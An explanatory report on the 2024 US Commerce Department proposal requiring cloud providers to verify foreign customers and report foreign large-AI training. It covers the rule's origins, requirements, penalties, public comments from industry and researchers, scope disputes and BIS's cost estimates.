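# How cloud providers answered the 2024 US proposal to verify foreign cloud customers and report foreign AI training

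## The proposed rule and where it came from

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would require American companies that rent out cloud infrastructure to verify their foreign customers' identities, make their foreign resellers do the same, and tell the government when a foreign customer trains a large artificial intelligence (AI) model on their machines. Commerce would also gain the power to bar particular foreigners, or everyone in a particular country, from American cloud accounts. Cloud companies, trade associations, think tanks and individuals filed nearly 500 comments. By late 2026 Commerce had not issued a final rule.

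The proposal began in January 2021, under President Donald Trump, as a measure against foreign hackers. President Joe Biden added the requirement to report foreign AI training in October 2023. The two purposes concern rather different customers, since a hacker may need only a cheap server for a short time, while training a large model takes a data centre full of specialised chips.

### Rented servers and the people who hide behind them

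With software as a service, such as web email, a cloud company runs the program and the customer uses it. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents processing, storage or networks and chooses the software to run on them, including the operating system. The provider keeps the hardware. The customer can rent a whole physical machine or a "virtual private server", a slice of a machine that behaves like a separate computer. Commerce's 2021 press release, *Commerce Department Seeks Input in Development of Cyber Rules*, blurred the line between IaaS and the rest of the cloud by describing IaaS as another name for cloud computing services.

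According to Commerce, four large providers dominate this market. The industry calls such firms hyperscalers, and well-known examples are Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google. The market also includes smaller hosting companies and many resellers, which buy capacity from a provider and sell it on.

The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), an early notice about the rule, described how foreign attackers exploit American cloud services. An attacker opens an account with an American provider, or buys access from someone who has one, and uses the rented machine against American targets. The attacker then destroys the evidence and moves to another service. Investigators who trace the attack to the server need a subpoena or some other legal demand to get the provider's records, and by the time they have one, the attacker has left. If the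 provider never checked the name on the account, its records may not identify the attacker.

When a foreign reseller holds the account, the American provider may know only the reseller, and the reseller may keep no record of its own customers' identities. A legal demand served on the provider then produces the reseller's name rather than the customer's. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that also runs export controls, wrote the proposal. In the text of the proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), BIS said that losing the trail also makes it harder for officials to identify victims and help them defend their networks.

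It is much less clear how often this happens. O'Brien (2021), then Trump's National Security Advisor, asserted that abuse of American IaaS had played a role in every cyber incident of the previous four years, including the breaches of the security company FireEye and the software company SolarWinds. He offered no evidence that this was true of every incident. Three years later, BIS conceded that it could not establish how many attacks had exploited weaknesses in IaaS products, and it did not estimate the rule's benefits in dollars.

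### From the 2021 order to the 2024 proposal

Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. Insurance Journal reported in *Trump Order Allows Government to Block Use of U.S. Cloud Services* (2021) that observers saw it as a response to the hacking campaign that had infected SolarWinds software and reached government agencies. The order relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute that lets a president who has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat regulate or block dealings with foreigners. President Barack Obama had declared the emergency used for this order in April 2015, over malicious cyber activity from abroad.

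Trump's order, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Federal Register, 2021), gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to propose two sets of regulations. One would require American IaaS providers to verify the identity of any foreign person who obtains an account. The other would let the Secretary ban or restrict accounts for foreign persons, or for people in foreign countries, with a record of malicious use. The order also allowed exemptions from the identity checks, including for providers that follow "security best practices" against abuse, so it already included an alternative to checking identities. A further section assigned work on voluntary information sharing among providers to the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security, and is not part of the later rule.

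The 180 days ended in July 2021 without a proposal. On 24 September, Commerce published an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, an optional step in which an agency asks for public input before drafting a rule. The notice contained fifteen questions, with answers due by 25 October.

Several of the questions covered points that were later disputed. Commerce asked whether a duty to check foreign customers would mean checking everyone, since a provider cannot tell who is foreign until it asks. It noted that foreign attackers can often acquire fake names and government documents, and asked whether monitoring accounts over time might work better than checking customers when they sign up. It also asked how the cloud business differs from industries already subject to such rules, and gave the example of the Treasury's regulations for banks. Banks have long had a "know your customer" (KYC) duty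 to establish who a customer really is before serving it. The proposal extends that duty to server rental.

Commerce received 21 comments. According to BIS's later summary, commenters generally supported verifying the identity of all prospective customers, though some thought it futile because skilled attackers would evade it. Most worried about the cost. Many hoped to earn an exemption through good security practices, while others opposed any exemptions. Some warned that the mere threat of account bans would drive foreign customers to foreign clouds. Commerce adopted several of the suggestions. It dropped the national identification numbers that Trump's order had listed among the records to keep, excluded the foreign subsidiaries of American providers, and let each provider design its own checks according to risk.

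Then little happened in public for some time. BIS took over the programme in 2022. In spring 2023, the Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy called for the government to carry out the 2021 order, as the law firm DWT (2024) noted.

On 30 October 2023, Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on AI, which Trump has since revoked. The order presents its two subsections on cloud customers as extensions of the 2021 emergency (Federal Register, 2023). The first gave Commerce 90 days to propose that providers report any foreign person who uses their service to train a large AI model with capabilities that could help in cyberattacks. Until Commerce settled on a definition, the order set a provisional threshold based mainly on computing power: more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations in training, on a very large cluster of machines in one data centre. The second subsection gave Commerce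 180 days to propose that providers make their foreign resellers verify identities too. In a message to Congress (U.S. House of Representatives, *House Document 118-75*), Biden justified both additions by the continuing "unusual and extraordinary threat" from malicious cyber activity, the wording IEEPA requires.

Biden's 90-day deadline fell on Sunday 28 January 2024. BIS filed its proposal with the Federal Register on Friday 26 January, and it was published on Monday 29 January. BIS had missed Trump's deadline by two and a half years but Biden's by only a day, which suggests that the AI order prompted it to finally publish the older scheme. The proposal covered both orders and reused the 2021 docket number, DOC-2021-0007. The public had 91 days to comment, until 29 April 2024.

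### What providers would have to do

The proposed rule's main requirement is a Customer Identification Program (CIP), a written KYC procedure that every American IaaS provider would have to adopt and follow. The provider would first determine whether a customer and all its beneficial owners are American. A beneficial owner is a person who exercises substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25 percent of it. If all of them are American, the rest of the rule would not apply to that account. If any is foreign, the provider would collect names, addresses, means of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and the IP addresses from which the customer uses the account.

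After collecting this information, the provider would have to verify it, through documents or other means, until it could form a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. Each CIP would set out what the provider does when it can't verify a customer: when to refuse an account, when to allow limited use under closer watch, when to close the account, and how an honest customer who fails the check can correct the problem. Providers would keep the records for at least two years after an account closes or the customer last uses it.

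The proposed rule defines a foreign reseller as a non-American person who holds an account with an American provider to resell its service. The provider would have to ensure that each foreign reseller runs a CIP to the same standard, and give Commerce a copy within ten days of a request. If there were evidence that a reseller was not meeting this standard, the provider would take steps to close the account. It would have to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem. The government would have to rely on American providers for enforcement because, as DWT pointed out, it would have no direct means of enforcing the rule against resellers.

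Every year each provider would certify its CIP, and those of its foreign resellers, to Commerce. In the first certification, the provider would describe its tools for verifying customers and for detecting malicious activity and large training runs. It would also report how many customers it had, list its foreign resellers, and give details of every foreign account whose holder it had been unable to verify. In later certifications, it would update this information and attest that it had revised its programme to meet new threats. A new company would have to file before it opened its first foreign account. Commerce could inspect any CIP, conduct its own assessments and ask for an audit.

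A separate duty covers AI training. A provider would have to report to Commerce within 15 days once it knows of a "covered transaction", meaning a deal by or for a foreign person that results, or could result, in the training of a large AI model of the kind described in Biden's order. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and a provider could not escape the duty by wilfully avoiding the facts. Resellers would report to their provider, which would pass the reports on. BIS left the technical definition of the models to later interpretive rules, so commenters had to judge this duty without knowing exactly which models would trigger it.

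A provider could ask the Secretary of Commerce to exempt it from the CIP requirement if it set up an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program (ADP), a programme for detecting and stopping misuse of its accounts. The Secretary would consult the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, and would consider, among other things, whether the provider cooperates with law enforcement and joins shared efforts to spot abuse. An exempt provider would still have to file the AI reports.

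Finally, the rule would let the Secretary of Commerce impose one of two "special measures" after an investigation. One would ban or restrict accounts for people in a foreign country where significant numbers of foreigners sell or obtain American IaaS for malicious use. The other would do the same for a particular foreign person with a pattern of such conduct. Before choosing, the Secretary would have to consider the harm to American providers' competitive position and to legitimate business. A measure would lapse after 365 days unless the Secretary extended it.

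BIS expected to require compliance within one year of publishing a final rule. It said providers would need some of that time to explain the requirements to their foreign resellers and gather information from them.

### Penalties

Trump's 2021 order set no penalties, and BIS proposed to use those of IEEPA. The maximum civil penalty is $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. OFAC (2025), the Treasury office that administers sanctions, raised the fixed amount from $368,136 to $377,700 in January 2025. That amount still applies in 2026 because a government shutdown prevented publication of the October 2025 price index. Without the index, the White House budget office had no basis for calculating a new amount, as Baker McKenzie explained in *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*. For a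 $10 million contract, the maximum penalty would be $20 million.

Wilful violations are crimes, with a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Violations include having no CIP, missing a certification or report, continuing to deal with a reseller that has no CIP, and making false statements to Commerce. BIS indicated that unintentional breaches would more likely lead to civil penalties.

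### What a comment docket does

A proposed rule is not legally binding. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how US agencies make rules, an agency ordinarily publishes its proposal, gives the public a chance to submit "data, views, or arguments", considers the submissions, and then issues a final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. The docket is the file that holds these documents, and most of it is public. Companies commenting on this proposal could mark business information as confidential, but they had to provide a public summary.

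An agency has to respond only to comments that courts would regard as "significant", according to the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress. A single comment that exposes a flaw in the agency's reasoning can therefore matter more than several hundred that only express opposition.

*The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (Levin, 2025) traces how courts came to require agencies to answer comments. The statute requires agencies to consider comments but does not explicitly require them to reply. For decades, judges considered an agency's replies as part of a broader test, under which a court may strike down a rule that is "arbitrary and capricious". In their view, an agency that ignored a serious objection had not reasoned properly. In 1977, for instance, a federal appeals court faulted an agency for leaving "vital questions" from the comments unanswered. Then in *Perez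 v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court described replying as a procedural duty in its own right. The Court did not need that remark to decide the case, but appeals courts have relied on it since.

So a company that files a comment is trying to change the officials' minds and preparing for a lawsuit in case that fails. Commenters with more resources have the advantage in both. Levin cites the legal scholar Jonathan Weinberg, who found that officials tend to pay more attention to industry and other experienced participants than to ordinary citizens.

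Commerce might have tried to skip notice and comment, since the Administrative Procedure Act exempts rules that involve a military or foreign affairs function. Trump's order ruled that out in practice by telling the Secretary to propose the regulations "for notice and comment". It is less clear whether a court would enforce the duty to respond to comments as strictly for a national security rule as for an ordinary one, but the older requirement of reasoned decision-making would probably apply either way.

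An agency has to answer comments only when it issues a final rule, so if it never issues one, it never has to answer them. Commerce has so far replied in print only to the 21 comments from 2021.

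## Who commented and what each asked Commerce to do

Counts of the 2024 comments differ slightly. Friedman's *BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers*, written for the trade publication Inside Cybersecurity, puts the total at nearly 500. *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024), a bulletin from the law firm Akin Gump dated the day the comment period closed, gives 522. The difference may come from submissions that BIS received but did not post, though neither source explains it.

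Neither source breaks down the total by type of commenter, so the balance of opinion across the docket is unknown. The organisations discussed below account for less than 5 percent of the comments. Individuals probably wrote many of the others, but that is a guess. Akin Gump reported that some commenters wanted Commerce to drop the disclosure requirements, while others wanted the rule to cover fewer products and providers.

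### The large cloud companies

Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft both filed letters in 2024. This section describes the letters from Friedman's reports, which quote only a sentence or so of each.

*Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal* (Friedman, 2024) reports that AWS asked Commerce to clarify the proposal and also objected to the scheme itself. AWS argued that the rule would undermine the government's security aims by driving customers to foreign cloud companies or to less secure machines on their own premises. It also said compliance would take resources away from more effective work against attackers.

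Microsoft's letter of 29 April was more accommodating, at least as described in *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* (Friedman, 2024). Microsoft asked Commerce to narrow the know-your-customer duty rather than drop it, by removing "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" and limiting collection to the data likely to be most useful.

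In May 2023, eight months before the proposal, Microsoft's paper *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* supported KYC duties for AI infrastructure. That is compatible with Microsoft's 2024 letter if the company accepted checks on the few customers who rent enough machines to train a leading AI model, but not on every foreigner who rents an ordinary server. Microsoft may also have supported KYC in principle but objected to the specific records the proposal required and the penalties attached.

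Microsoft seems to have doubted the use of identity checks against hackers before it supported KYC in AI. Inside Cybersecurity's *Cloud service providers argue for 'risk-based approach' to prevent abuse* describes Microsoft and Google Cloud asking Commerce to walk back a "Trump era proposal" because they already had measures against abuse. That wording suggests the article concerns the 2021 round of comments. In it, Microsoft questioned whether the government should rely on providers to verify identity at all, given how sophisticated attackers are.

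The letters from Google's, Oracle's and IBM's trade associations give some indication of what the three companies wanted in 2024. They are weaker evidence than a company's own letter, because an association needs a position that all its members can accept.

### The trade associations

On 29 April, the last day for comments, eleven associations sent a joint letter to Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo and copied two White House cybersecurity officials. The Computer & Communications Industry Association published the letter (CCIA, 2024). The signatories included the US Chamber of Commerce, the Information Technology Industry Council and the Cybersecurity Coalition. Two groups that represent foreign business also signed, the Japan Electronics and Information Technology Industries Association and the Representative of German Industry and Trade.

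The associations' letter urged Commerce to reconsider the identity-checking programme (CIP) and put more weight on the exemption for providers with an abuse-deterrence programme (ADP). The associations relied on a 2023 report by the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), which concluded that identity checks were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign attackers. They also wanted a separate rule for AI reporting, and suggested requiring reports only about customers from "countries of concern".

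Several signatories also filed their own comments, so a count of submissions overstates how many independent opinions the industry offered. The Chamber and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition both warned that providers would have to "set up entirely new compliance teams to develop, implement, and maintain" their checks, and both followed this with nearly the same sentence about banks. The two groups evidently shared text or drew on a common draft, so the repetition is not independent confirmation of their argument, though it does not make the argument wrong.

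The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (i2Coalition) represents web hosts, data centres, cloud providers and companies that register domain names. It has more than 100 member brands, and most of its members are small or medium-sized. It asked for the most, calling on Commerce in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) to withdraw the proposal and look for alternatives. It argued that Commerce had no substantial evidence that identity checks would work, had defined IaaS too vaguely and had badly underestimated the costs.

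In case Commerce went ahead anyway, i2Coalition proposed safe harbours, meaning practices that would automatically count as compliance. Services sold mainly to individuals and small businesses would need no CIP. For other services, a provider could treat a customer as American if the customer signed up from an American IP address, gave an American billing address or certified that it was American. A provider could accept a foreign individual's own statement of identity unless it had specific reasons to doubt it.

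The fallback is close to withdrawal, because these safe harbours would leave little of the identity check in place for the people it is meant to catch. Elsewhere in the same filing, i2Coalition points out that determined attackers can mask their location with widely available services. An attacker could therefore appear to sign up from an American address, and the provider would have no duty to look further.

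In its filing, the i2Coalition also argues against an earlier comment that supported a broad rule. In February 2022, between the two rounds, the Motion Picture Association told Commerce that the definition of IaaS covered web hosting and domain registration. The film industry wants such companies to know their customers because it spends a good deal of effort trying to identify the operators of pirate sites. This would explain its interest in a rule about foreign hackers, though the motive is an inference.

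The US Chamber of Commerce has a much wider membership, including global cloud companies, banks and businesses in many other industries that rent cloud services. Voci (2024), writing for the Chamber, asked the government to "revise or rescind" Trump's 2021 order and asked Commerce to eliminate the CIP or narrow it significantly. If Commerce kept the CIP, the Chamber wanted lighter duties for smaller providers. It also wanted the checks to apply only to customers from countries of concern, or at least to exempt customers from allied countries and major trading partners.

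CCIA, whose members include major IaaS providers, also filed separately. Its filing, *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association*, cites a Google Cloud post as evidence of those providers' standing in security, so it probably reflects Google's views to some extent. CCIA asked Commerce to make the ADP the primary way of dealing with abuse and argued that parts of the proposal exceeded the powers Congress granted under IEEPA.

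The larger associations may have favored the ADP for a practical reason. BIS could not rescind the presidential orders it was acting on, but it could have enlarged the exemption on its own authority, since Trump's order allowed for one. An association that wanted the CIP to matter less could ask for a larger exemption without waiting for a president to change policy.

BSA, an association of business software companies, took a milder position. Its members include Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, along with many companies that mainly sell finished software, such as Salesforce and Zoom. BSA (2024) accepted that Commerce might keep the CIP and proposed detailed changes to it. Under its proposals, providers would keep customer records for at most 90 days, rather than at least two years, and could let customers start using an account while still verifying them. Providers would update Commerce only after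 a significant change to their programme, instead of certifying it every year. The rule would carry no criminal penalties.

BSA also wanted the rule to state that it excludes software as a service and platform as a service (where customers build applications with tools the cloud company supplies and manages). Many BSA members sell these services, and a clear exclusion would exempt those products from the rule.

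On AI, BSA was more favourable to KYC than the other industry groups. It wrote that such requirements "can play an important role" if the government aims them at the most capable models. Microsoft took a similar position in 2023. BSA preferred a version in which foreign customers would have to report their use of very large amounts of computing power to the US government, and the cloud provider would only check that they had done so.

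NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses, opposed broad mandates for either customer verification or AI training reports. NetChoice (2024) preferred voluntary industry practices for identity checks, with targeted criteria for high-risk customers. It warned against an "FDA for AI", although the proposal would require reports on large models, not government approval of them. It also raised the federal government's dependence on Microsoft, cited the company's security failures and urged agencies to buy from a wider range of suppliers. This request has little to do with verifying foreign customers, but it would help Microsoft's competitors for government contracts. It shows that the technology industry used the docket for more than defending a common position.

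Other business groups had narrower concerns. The US-China Business Council (USCBC, 2024) asked BIS to work with industry on a "narrowly targeted" system. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), another signatory of the joint letter, argued that the proposal would probably undermine its own security objectives and American efforts on privacy and international data transfers.

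The Blockchain Association (2024) wrote mainly to put its reading of the proposal on record. It read the duties as not applying to the people and companies that run blockchain networks, partly because BIS had not mentioned them. The Chamber asked Commerce to confirm the same point. If BIS issued a final rule without correcting this reading, the industry could cite BIS's silence as support.

### Researchers and advocates

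Among the organisations covered here, support for the proposal came from policy researchers rather than companies. Feldgoise and Dohmen, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, called customer identification "an important step" despite its limitations. They advised BIS to proceed with that part alone, refining it with providers to keep the cost down. They said AI reporting should wait until allied governments adopted matching rules, and that BIS should first explain more clearly what risks the reports would address.

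The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, thought the rule too weak. In its *Comment on the Commerce Department's Proposed Cloud Computing Rules* (2024), the group observed that BIS would mostly examine providers' written procedures and do little to find out whether they followed them. It proposed that every provider, whether it had a CIP or an ADP, submit a small random sample of cases each year to show how it had treated actual customers. The group also suggested reporting foreign purchases of cloud resources that could make it substantially easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

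Sampling cases could reveal when a company has a good written policy but applies it badly, which an annual certification of the policy would not. But sampling would also mean sending files on individual customers to the government, which would add to the concerns about personal data that other commenters raised.

Two other research organisations shared the industry's doubts about identity checks. In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, supported the goal of stopping foreign abuse of American clouds but considered the proposed means ineffective. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST, 2024) focused on making the ADP usable. It asked BIS to give providers making an honest effort time to set one up, specify its minimum elements and give providers due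 process before revoking an exemption.

Civil-liberties groups raised different objections. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) asked Commerce to change the proposal to reduce its privacy risks. The Global Network Initiative (GNI, 2024), a group of technology companies and human-rights organisations, was also concerned about how providers would collect and disclose users' information. The Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) warned of harm to online speech and commerce.

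The table sets out the requests of the commenters who addressed both main duties.

| Commenter | Customer identification | Reports on AI training |
|---|---|---|
| i2Coalition | Withdraw it, or else add broad safe harbours | Delay until the public can comment on the technical definition; let providers rely on customers' statements |
| Voci, for the US Chamber | Eliminate it or narrow it significantly | Separate rule, limited to countries of concern and very large amounts of compute |
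| NetChoice | Replace it with voluntary practices and targeted checks | Reconsider; report malicious conduct instead |
| CCIA and ten other associations | Put more weight on abuse prevention | Separate rule, perhaps limited to countries of concern |
| BSA | Narrow it and improve the exemption | Separate rule; customers report their own use of compute |
| Feldgoise and Dohmen, CSET | Go ahead, with refinements | Wait for allies to adopt matching rules |
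| Center for AI Policy | Go ahead, with stronger enforcement | Keep, and extend to help with weapons |

BSA, CSET, the Chamber and the joint letter all asked BIS not to advance both duties together, though they disagreed about whether the rule was worth having. Several of these commenters do not fit on a single scale from support to opposition. BSA thought KYC could help oversee AI but expected less from it against hackers, while CSET wanted to start with the checks aimed at hackers and leave AI for later.

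### Large providers and small hosts

The associations' requests also reflect their members' different businesses. Part of the cost of checking identities is fixed, because even a company with few customers has to design the procedure, connect it to its sign-up page and store the records securely. One i2Coalition member estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of dedicated engineering work and more than $1 million. A $1 million cost works out to $1,000 per customer for a company with 1,000 customers, but $1 per customer for a company with a million. The Chamber also warned that the costs could be prohibitive for small firms and new entrants.

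Large providers can absorb that expense more easily, but they probably have many more foreign customers and resellers, so losing business abroad may be the greater danger for them. AWS's warning about customers moving to foreign clouds fits this explanation, as does the Chamber's long discussion of the European market. The explanation is an inference, since no large provider said exactly this in the comments described here.

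The ADP would probably also suit large companies better. They already employ specialists to detect abuse, whereas Voci noted that small providers often cannot afford advanced tools against fraud and stolen accounts. Large companies could therefore most easily earn an exemption based on such work, although they need it least. The i2Coalition signed the joint letter calling for more emphasis on the ADP, but warned in its own filing that qualifying could be more burdensome than the CIP. For a small host with no security team, withdrawal of the proposed rule would be safer.

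AWS and Microsoft both asked Commerce to change its approach, although large companies sometimes welcome regulation whose fixed costs weigh most heavily on smaller competitors. One plausible reason is that the rule would have given them an advantage over small American hosts but a disadvantage against foreign clouds, which would not have to verify their customers.

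## Which services and customers the rule would reach, and what it would cost

A provider's costs under the rule would depend on which of its services count as IaaS and how many of its customers it would have to check. BIS's proposal was unclear about both, and BIS assumed very few customers when it estimated the cost.

### The definition and the preamble

The Bureau of Industry and Security took its definition of an IaaS product from Trump's 2021 order. The product must provide "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources", and the customer must be able to use it to "deploy and run software that is not predefined, including operating systems and applications". A rented virtual server meets both conditions, because the customer decides what to install on it. Web email provides storage, but its users can run only the email program, so it fails the second condition.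 The definition includes free trials and "managed" products, where the provider looks after part of the configuration.

BIS read the definition more broadly in the preamble, the explanation published with the rule's text. It wrote that the definition includes all services for which the customer "does not manage or control the underlying hardware" and contracts with someone else for access to it. This test omits the condition about software, so taken literally it would include web email, whose users don't control the machines that store their messages.

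The preamble then names content delivery networks, proxy services and domain name resolution as services the definition would cover. A content delivery network keeps copies of a website's files on servers in many places, so that visitors can load them from nearby. A proxy relays a user's traffic, so the site receives the proxy's address instead of the user's. Domain name resolution looks up the numerical address for a website's name.

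These services don't ordinarily let customers run their own software. As i2Coalition pointed out, a content delivery network's customer chooses which files to copy but cannot install an operating system or run a program on the network's servers. Some of these networks also sell a service that runs customers' code, which would probably meet the definition even without the preamble.

BIS may have had a good reason to want proxies in the rule, since attackers use them to hide their location. But the definition came from a presidential order, and BIS could interpret it but not expand it. If BIS tried to penalise a company for failing to verify its proxy customers, the company could point to the text of the regulation and would have the stronger argument. Few companies would want to risk that dispute, though, because the maximum penalty was at least $377,700 per violation. In *Commerce Department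 Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, a law firm's note to clients, Slack, Duffy and colleagues listed the three added services among the reasons for technology companies to study the proposal closely.

### VPNs, blogs and platforms

i2Coalition argued that the preamble could bring in virtual private networks (VPNs). A VPN encrypts a user's traffic and sends it through the provider's server, so it is easy to describe as a kind of proxy. Its users can choose a few settings, such as the server's location, but cannot run their own programs on the server. VPNs therefore seem to fall outside the regulation's text and inside the preamble's list. This is a strong example for i2Coalition, because many ordinary people use VPNs and the uncertainty comes directly from BIS's own words.

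i2Coalition's argument about blogs is weaker. It concerns the word "predefined", which BIS did not define. The Motion Picture Association argued that the rule should include web hosting because the customer's software is not predefined. i2Coalition replied that every blog-hosting platform would then count too, and anyone starting a blog would first have to go through a CIP. It added that if storing and transmitting a user's code were enough, email, messaging and cloud storage would also qualify.

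But a blogger usually picks from templates and features the platform wrote, which is the most natural meaning of "predefined", and the preamble does not mention blogs. By contrast, an ordinary web host that lets customers upload and run their own scripts provides more or less what the definition describes, so the Motion Picture Association was probably right about a good part of the hosting business. It was less successful with domain registration, which BIS expressly excluded.

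i2Coalition offered BIS narrower wording. "Software" would mean only applications that can execute code capable of harming other systems. Software would be "not predefined" only if the customer had complete control over its contents and capabilities, so choosing from a menu of ready-made templates or scripts would not count. This would settle the question of blogs. It might also create a loophole, because a provider could block a few functions on a rented server and then claim that the customer lacked complete control.

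The coalition also feared that the rule would treat websites built on rented servers as "resellers" of IaaS, even sites that accept résumés or have a comment box. The proposed text does not support this reading. A reseller account is one used to pass IaaS products on to a third party, and commenting on a website doesn't let a person run software on its server.

BSA thought the definition already excluded software as a service and platform as a service, since customers of both use software that the provider has predefined, and it wanted BIS to say so. The definition clearly excludes finished software, but it is doubtful that it excludes platforms, whose customers write and run their own applications, because it mentions "applications" as well as operating systems. The next sentence of the definition supports BSA's reading better, because it describes a typical IaaS customer as controlling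 the operating system, and on a platform the provider usually does that. BSA also wrote that malicious use of such products posed little risk, but gave no evidence.

### Blockchains

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many independent computers keep in agreement. The Blockchain Association (2024) asked BIS to confirm in the final rule that blockchain participants, including miners, validators, node operators and software developers, are neither IaaS providers nor resellers. Miners and validators check transactions and add them to the record. The association argued that these participants may rent cloud servers but do not offer IaaS, because they carry out specific tasks with software that the blockchain's protocol defines in advance.

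It also relied on the proposal's definition of an account, which requires "a formal business relationship" in which someone records the details of transactions. A validator generally has no such relationship with the people whose transactions it processes, and does not know who they are.

The point about accounts is more convincing. Some blockchains let users add their own programs, called smart contracts, which the network's computers then run, so "predefined" does not describe everything a validator executes. But no validator signs these users up, and a CIP depends on someone signing up customers. A company that sold subscriptions to its own nodes would have accounts and could not use this argument.

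The association supported its argument from BIS's silence by noting that BIS had not estimated any costs for the industry or asked whether participants could comply. It's at least as likely that BIS had not thought about blockchains. Either way, a sentence in the final rule would have settled the question, and would not have weakened the rule if the association was right that attackers generally do not launch attacks from blockchain systems.

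### Why a provider would have to question everyone

The duty to verify identity would apply only to foreign customers, but BSA, i2Coalition and CCIA (2024) all argued that in practice a provider would have to check every customer.

A provider can't tell whether a customer is American or foreign without asking, so it has to ask every customer. Because a foreign attacker can claim to be American, the provider also has to check the customers who say they are American before it can be confident that their accounts are exempt. This means checking actual Americans, to whom the rule was never meant to apply.

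The proposal's definition of a US person makes it harder to tell which customers are foreign. It covers citizens, permanent residents, entities organised under American law, and anyone located in the United States, so a French tourist in Chicago and an American citizen living in Paris are both US persons. A billing address or IP address is some evidence of whether a customer is foreign, but not proof.

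The wording of § 7.302(d) of the proposed rule supports most of the objection. Its minimum list of data applies only to a "potential foreign customer or foreign beneficial owner", so an American would not have to supply everything on it. But each Customer Identification Program (CIP) must specify what identifying information the provider will obtain from "each potential customer" to find out whether that customer is American. The provider must also exercise "reasonable due diligence to ascertain the true identity" of anyone who claims to be a US person, so a checkbox at sign-up would not be enough.

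The proposed rule is inconsistent about how an American account becomes exempt. One paragraph exempts the account once the provider "determines" that the customer and all beneficial owners are US persons. A later paragraph exempts it if the provider "verifies" this through the same procedures it uses for foreign customers. i2Coalition adopted the stricter reading, under which Americans would have to pass the same identity check as foreign customers to qualify for the exemption. Under the preamble, providers would collect the minimum data from all prospective customers but verify only the foreign ones.

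The associations were right that a provider would have to question every customer and could not take people's word that they were American. But the rule would let providers use methods other than documents and adjust their checks to the risk, so not every American would have to send in a passport. For a cheap server, it might be enough that the customer's name, payment card and telephone number all match American records.

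BIS did not say whether less extensive checks of customers would be enough to comply. i2Coalition complained that only extensive, document-based checks of every customer would clearly comply, and that the threat of penalties would push providers towards them. BIS knew of the problem, since it had asked commenters whether the required data would let providers tell foreign customers from others.

A final rule could have dealt with much of this by listing which combinations of evidence are enough to treat a customer as American. i2Coalition's proposed safe harbour would accept a single sign, such as an American IP address, which is very easy to fake. Requiring several consistent signs, and no evidence to the contrary, would be harder to get around and would still spare most Americans a document check. Questioning every customer would also leave providers holding more personal data, whatever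 method they used.

### What a check would involve

The provider would have to record a foreign customer's address, including the locations from which the customer will use the service. A business would have to give every name it has traded under, the jurisdiction whose laws it exists under, and the names of its beneficial owners. Payment details could include a cryptocurrency wallet. The provider would also log the IP address, date and time whenever someone used or administered the account, to keep checking who controls it.

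The provider would have to verify the customer and the beneficial owners before opening the account. Its Customer Identification Program (CIP) would describe any documents it accepts, how it establishes that they are valid, and any other methods it uses. If these methods failed to verify a company, or raised doubts about it, the provider would look further into the individuals behind the account, including its signatories. After opening the account, the provider would have to recheck the information periodically and require customers to report new beneficial owners.

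BIS believed that many providers already collect the basic data. That is probably true of email addresses and payment details, which the 2021 commenters said providers normally require. i2Coalition replied that existing sign-up systems collect this information for billing and were not designed to examine identity documents or compare them with a live image of the customer. A provider without a system that can do this would have to hire a verification company and rebuild its sign-up process around that company's product.

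Identifying beneficial owners would probably be the hardest part of complying. At most four people can each own 25 percent of a company, but any number might exercise "substantial control". BIS left the meaning of that phrase open and asked for comments on it. i2Coalition said that providers rarely ask about ownership now and that many private companies consider it commercially sensitive. Public records for a listed company show its direct shareholders, but the rule would also reach a person who controls a shareholder. BSA objected that providers would have to search for ownership information regardless of a customer's size or industry, and whether or not it is publicly traded.

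Providers would have to identify beneficial owners mainly for accounts held by companies, since an individual who rents a small server has none to find. An average cost per customer is therefore of little use to a provider that doesn't know how many of its customers are businesses.

### Commerce's estimate

BIS estimated that the rule would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year in total. The table gives BIS's figures for each task, with one-off costs spread over ten years at an annual discount rate of 7 percent. The low total in the table is slightly above $270,672 because BIS calculated that figure with a 3 percent rate.

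| Task | Low estimate, per year | High estimate, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the rule | $3,004 | $397,308 |
| Developing a CIP | $25,122 | $2,307,484 |
| Implementing it, mainly by checking customers | $77,880 | $71,532,780 |
| Updating the CIP | $97,440 | $72,789,288 |
| Annual certification | $34,580 | $6,644,429 |
| Educating foreign resellers | $13,082 | $2,883,744 |
| Processing reports on resellers and AI training | $25,525 | $15,155,250 |
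| Total | $276,633 | $171,710,283 |

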